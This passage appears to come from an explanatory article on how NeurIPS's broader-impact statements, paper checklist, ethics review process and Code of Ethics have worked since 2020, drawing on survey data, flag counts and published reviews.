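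Abuhamad and Rheault found that 44% of respondents thought "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 56% did not. Some supporters valued thinking about impact more than the written statement, and one said the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". When asked what would have helped them most, 92% wanted examples of good statements.

The survey appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2020, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*. The organisers included Raji; Solon Barocas, who had co-founded the FAT/ML workshop on fairness; and Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of AI safety (Ashurst, Campbell et al., 2020). Campbell (2021) explained that they gave most of the day to panel discussions because they wanted the research community to help settle these questions. The 2021 program chairs considered views from the workshop when they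 revised the rule.

### What the statements contained

For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. Ashurst was not a neutral observer, having helped write the guide that NeurIPS recommended, but most of the study consists of simple counts, and the data are public.

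Authors opted out in about 10% of the papers. The researchers assumed that any statement longer than 60 words was an attempt, and they read the 361 shorter ones themselves. They classed 185 of these as opting out, including 45 of the 74 they found ambiguous. The share of opt-outs would have been about 7% if they had counted all 74 as attempts, and about 11% if they had counted all 74 as opting out, so these judgements make little difference to the result.

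The subject of the paper made a much larger difference.

| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Three quarters of the theory papers included some discussion of broader impact, even though NeurIPS had told theorists that they could skip it. In the applied papers, statements averaged 265 words for health and 166 words for the 96 papers on computer vision. Statements averaged 182 words when all of a paper's authors worked in the United States, compared with 135 when all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that company policies and different attitudes to ethics might explain this gap, but authors may also write less in a second language.

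Ashurst and colleagues compared how much the statements discussed good and bad effects by counting synonyms of "positive" and "negative", excluding those that followed a word such as "not". The average statement contained 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms of "strength" were about twice as common as synonyms of "limitation". The researchers called the counts a crude proxy. For example, a sentence saying that a method could help hospitals would not add to the positive count.

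Still, 80% of the statements contained at least one of the negative words, whereas only two of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned harm. The samples and methods differ, but the gap is so wide that the rule almost certainly led more authors to write about harm.

Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements closely and sorted their contents by subject. According to Ashurst and colleagues, this analysis found that 24% of the statements mentioned bias, 21% robustness and reliability, and 19% privacy. The environment came up in 10% and labour in only 6%, although Hecht and colleagues had made job losses one of their main examples. Authors mostly raised problems that machine-learning researchers already studied, which fits the earlier finding that few had sought outside help.

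Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that some authors mentioned no negative effects or said there were none. Others discussed only what their method would do for machine learning. Ashurst and colleagues gave similar examples from the full set, including authors who considered only the next six months or wrote about reproducibility instead. They partly blamed NeurIPS, which had given little guidance and had not explained precisely what the statements were for. Some authors may have been thinking of grant applications, where a "broader impacts" section usually advertises benefits.

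The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", which could be a reasonable answer for a paper that proved an abstract theorem. The longest was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won one of that year's best-paper awards. It was 4,337 words long, about 26 times the average, and discussed deliberate misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, and it listed who was responsible for each analysis. Few university groups could spare anyone for that work. OpenAI had also published a report on the possible misuse of GPT-3's predecessor in 2019, so it might have written much of the analysis without the rule.

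These studies examined only the statements in accepted papers, though most submissions were rejected, and they did not measure whether the requirement changed research. A researcher might have abandoned a risky project because of the rule and left no statement, or written a thoughtful statement and continued the same work. Measuring the effect would have required tracking which projects researchers chose over several years. NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section in 2021, so authors never wrote a second round of statements with the first year's examples to learn from.

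## What replaced the statement, and how well does ethics review work?

In 2021 the program chairs replaced the compulsory broader-impact section with a paper checklist, a set of questions that authors answer at the end of the paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues explained that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs had read a survey of the previous year's authors and tested draft questions on volunteers. Ethics review, which had begun in 2020 alongside the statements, continued as a separate process.

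### The paper checklist

Most of the questions ask whether the paper discloses something, such as its limitations or the code and data needed to repeat its main experiments. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" and can add a short justification or point to the relevant section. The chairs generally preferred "yes" but promised that "no" would not be grounds for rejection. They put the questions in the paper-formatting template, hoping authors would see them while still writing.

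They also told reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. Jessica Hullman had complained that the 2020 rules gave authors a reason to keep quiet about dangers. The change only partly answered her complaint, because reviewers could still flag a candid paper.

On societal impact, the checklist covered only negative effects, which authors could discuss anywhere in the paper. This discussion counted toward the page limit, unlike the 2020 statements. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the space for societal impact, but authors could use it for other material, such as another experiment.

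The rule is much the same in 2026. The NeurIPS handbook requires the checklist but not a section called "broader impacts", though it says authors should still consider possible negative effects. Accepted papers must also include the checklist in their final version, which was optional in 2021.

### What authors wrote when they had a choice

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, found a discussion of societal impact in 768 (32.9%) of the papers accepted in 2021, based on a search for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact". In 2020, when a broader-impact section was compulsory, about 90% of papers included some attempt at one.

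The search may have missed some discussions that used other words. To check, the researchers read a dozen of the 1,566 remaining papers and found no such discussions. But if a fifth of the remaining papers had contained a discussion, there would still have been a 7% chance of finding none in twelve, and the share of all papers with one would have been about 46%. Even that would be a steep fall from 2020, so many authors had probably written their statements only because they had to.

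Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the discussions, chosen at random. Only 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and five papers (2.2%) put one into practice. One of the five noted that training large models harms the environment and offered an algorithm that needed much less computation.

More often, authors described the problem as outside their control. They mentioned malicious users in 33 discussions and warned about using the method in the wrong setting in 41. In another 18, they said that theoretical work had no societal impact. Some authors left the problem to practitioners or to future research. Others said they shared it with their whole subfield. In one paper on clustering (sorting data into groups), for example, the authors acknowledged that such methods can raise fairness and privacy problems but expected to add no new ones.

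Liu and colleagues worried that writing such passages could strengthen researchers' belief that they are not responsible for the effects of their work. Their study could not test this because it examined texts, not beliefs. Some researchers may have been right that they could do little about those effects, since a general method can have many uses that its inventors never see.

### How a paper goes through ethics review

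An ethics review starts when a technical reviewer or an area chair flags a paper. The 2026 review form lists eight kinds of major concern, including research on people, privacy, discrimination, and safety and security. NeurIPS tells reviewers to flag a paper only if the concern would justify rejection once confirmed, and not to lower their score in the meantime. Reviewers who are already certain of a violation should tell the area chair instead of asking for an ethics review, so the number of flags leaves out some of the clearest cases.

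The organisers then assign the paper to ethics reviewers, who each review up to five papers. In 2021 each paper had two ethics reviewers, and the organisers used an algorithm to match papers to reviewers' expertise and spread the work evenly. In 2026 the main ethics review period ran from 6 to 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August.

Ethics reviewers describe the risks and recommend changes. The authors and technical reviewers see these comments but not the ethics reviewers' names. The authors can respond, and the area chair considers the exchange when making a recommendation. Only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that such rejections are rare and that authors in past cases received detailed guidance and an invitation to resubmit. The conference does not publicly label flagged submissions. If a paper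 is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish its ethics reviews.

### Flags and rejections since 2020

In the first year, the chairs sent a flagged paper to ethics review only if its technical reviews were strong. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blog post that quotes the chairs' account, reports that thirteen papers qualified. The chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. The account does not give the outcome for the other two.

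Liu and colleagues incorrectly state that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The 2020 call for papers allowed rejection for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", and VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reports the four rejections. Liu and colleagues may have been thinking of NeurIPS's narrower promise not to reject a paper solely because of its broader-impact section.

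The 2021 chairs wanted all authors to learn from the process, so they sent every flagged paper to ethics review, even those unlikely to be accepted on technical grounds. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one main-track paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. In the new Datasets and Benchmarks track, which joined the process late, ten papers were flagged and one was rejected partly for ethical reasons.

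| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Ethics reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 (reviewed) | Not given | 22 |
| 2021 (main track) | 265 | 2.9% | 105 |
| 2022 | 474 or 500 | 4.4% or 4.6% | 128 |
| 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 |
| 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 |
| 2025 | Not given | Not given | 641 |

The 2024 figures come from that year's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2024). The 2025 fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) gives the number of ethics reviewers, but neither it nor the NeurIPS program chairs' report on 2025 gives the number of flagged papers. The 2024 count of flagged papers therefore appears to be the latest published.

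Two reports give different counts of flagged papers for 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives a total of 500, with 419 in the main track and 81 in Datasets and Benchmarks. NeurIPS (2023) gives 474, with 362 and 112 in the same tracks. The later report calls its statistics preliminary and does not explain the difference.

On either count, the share of papers flagged fell in 2023. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without giving a reason, and by the 2023 ethics review co-chairs' count they did so for 80 of the 362 main-track papers. In 2023 reviewers had to name at least one area of concern, which probably discouraged careless flags. The co-chairs took the fall as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously, but the rule change is a simpler explanation. The share then rose to its highest level in 2024, which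 doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become less ethical.

The subjects of the flags also changed. Main-track flags for discrimination, bias or fairness rose from 47 in 2022 (13% of flagged papers) to 122 in 2023 (31% of the 395 flagged papers). The co-chairs gave the 2023 share as 33.7%, but they seem to have divided by the 2022 total.

### Do reviewers flag the right papers?

The best evidence on how well ethics review works comes from a 2021 experiment in which two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random selection would have given an expected overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the committees did better than chance, but a paper flagged by the first had only about a one-in-eight chance of being flagged by the second.

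Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. Among papers with two ethics reviews, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61%, and in 42% of those cases the other did see one. The two reviewers therefore split on about 26% of the papers (0.61 × 0.42). Both saw an issue in 39% and neither did in about 35%. If they had answered "yes" or "no" at random in the same proportions, they would have split on about half the papers. They disagreed more about whether authors had adequately acknowledged a problem, splitting on about 35% of the papers (0.82 × 0.43).

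The papers in which neither ethics reviewer saw an issue were mostly false alarms. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers for badly presented results. Others had reported plagiarism, which the form listed by mistake and the program chairs were supposed to handle. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues had to read 115 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged without choosing a category, and found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them. False alarms take time that volunteers could spend on papers with real problems.

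Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. Late in the 2021 process, the chairs found some of these by searching submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as Tiny Images, and for work on surveillance or generating faces and voices. The 2022 chairs used keyword searches too. These searches can find a withdrawn dataset by name, but they are much less likely to find a danger that the authors never mention.

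NeurIPS has since made the form clearer. It no longer lists plagiarism, and each option describes a specific concern. The 2022 and 2023 reports include no test like the two-committee one, so they don't show whether flagging has become more consistent.

Dataset papers raised proportionally more ethical problems than other research. Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81 flagged papers in the 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks track. They classed 25 as serious and four as severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, often after long discussions of consent, privacy or material copied from websites. The track chairs made the final decisions.

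### Did the reviews change papers?

Ethics reviewers mostly asked for more discussion. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material, and only 6% recommended removing any. About half asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and 27% asked for steps to reduce it.

Some ethics reviewers went further. One asked a paper's authors to drop experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Another asked authors to remove the Tiny Images dataset, and they agreed, explaining that they had used it only because an earlier paper had. Whenever authors replied to an ethics review that made suggestions, they were open to at least some of them.

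The sample is favourable because it includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review but leaves out 215 rejected papers whose reviews were not public. Authors who hope to be accepted also have a strong reason to agree with a reviewer. Across all flagged papers in 2021, only 31% of the ethics reviews received a reply. The organisers checked that authors had made the requested changes only when acceptance depended on them, so most other promises relied on the authors' good faith.

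The program chairs accepted 16% of flagged papers that year, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Ethics review did not necessarily cause the difference. Reviewers sometimes flagged papers because they disliked them, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions.

### The Code of Ethics

In 2020 NeurIPS gave authors only one sentence on possible ethical grounds for rejection, which mentioned unfair bias and work whose main purpose was harm. The board then asked the general chair to form a committee, which included machine-learning researchers, AI ethics specialists and two legal scholars. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) describes how the committee expanded guidance that the first ethics reviewers had received privately. NeurIPS released a provisional Code of Ethics in 2022 and the full code in 2023.

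The code in the 2026 handbook covers both how researchers do their work and what others might do with it. Researchers must pay crowd workers at least the local minimum wage, follow their institution's procedures for research on people, and avoid withdrawn datasets unless they are auditing or criticising them. Many of the items on societal impact are only requests to consider or communicate a risk, but a few are outright bans.

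The code bans research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Because the ban applies only to a paper's primary goal, a paper on guiding missiles would probably break it, but one on tracking moving objects in video might not, even if an army could use the method. Authors who expose a security flaw in someone else's system must follow the owner's procedure for reporting it. The code also says that models with a high risk of misuse should be released with safeguards.

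NeurIPS can investigate a violation at any time, including after publication. It may remove people from the reviewing system, revoke a paper's publication status, inform the authors' employers, share their names with related conferences, or impose sanctions at future meetings.

The "Safety" item covers technology that could foreseeably harm, injure or kill people through direct use, side effects or misuse. It does not mention misaligned AI or loss of human control, although the code's reading list includes an introduction to AI safety. "Side effects" could include those of a system that pursues the wrong goal, and a reviewer could flag a paper on such a system under "safety and security". But the code gives ethics reviewers no standard for judging whether, for example, a training method makes a model more likely to deceive its developers. Its item on deception is about people using AI for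 fraud, harassment or political manipulation.

### The charge of ideological policing

The 2020 rejections led to a public argument. GeekWire reported that Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, called them alarming on Twitter. He asked how the conference would guard against "ideological biases" and why it was judging the ethics of technical papers at all. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, replied that critics like Domingos lacked skills in qualitative work and dismissed it as a slippery slope.

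Chowdhury's reply defends the expertise of ethics reviewers, but experts can still be biased. Computational Complexity made the more careful argument that rejecting a paper could be legitimate if its authors had broken professional ethics or relied on biased data. Such rejections, however, could easily lead to rejecting papers because people dislike their questions or results. Outsiders could not tell which kind of rejection the four papers had received in 2020, because they did not know the chairs' criteria.

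Domingos also disputed part of the reason for ethics review, arguing in an essay in *The Spectator Australia* that progressives attribute prejudice to algorithms that plainly cannot have any. But an algorithm can repeat the discrimination in its training data without being prejudiced, and an ethics reviewer can ask authors to measure whether it does. Measurement cannot as easily settle whether researchers should predict attractiveness at all. The ethics reviewer who objected to those experiments said the question was not "devoid of politics".

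The 2021 chairs described their aim as "educational, not prohibitive", and their decisions mostly fit that description. They rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds out of more than 9,000 submissions, far from the widespread policing that Domingos feared. Authors who thought a decision was unfair could also cite the published guidelines and the later code. But a request from someone who advises the program chairs carries more weight than a suggestion, and the split verdicts show that the advice depends partly on who gives it. None of the published studies tests whether ethics reviewers' politics affect their judgements. The reviews of rejected papers would be the most useful evidence, but most are private.

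### Adoption elsewhere

By the end of 2021, other conferences had also taken steps to set ethical expectations for research. Bengio and colleagues named ICLR, the computer-vision conference CVPR, and the language-processing conferences ACL and EMNLP. Beygelzimer and colleagues took some of the ideas for the NeurIPS checklist from NAACL, another language-processing conference, which already had its own ethics questions.

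Luccioni and colleagues, who ran the NeurIPS process, wrote in 2022 that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had cited it as an impetus for starting major ethics reviews of their own. They did not say what each institution had borrowed. Their account indicates that these reviews help decide whether a project gets approval, so an institution can ask for changes before the research begins.
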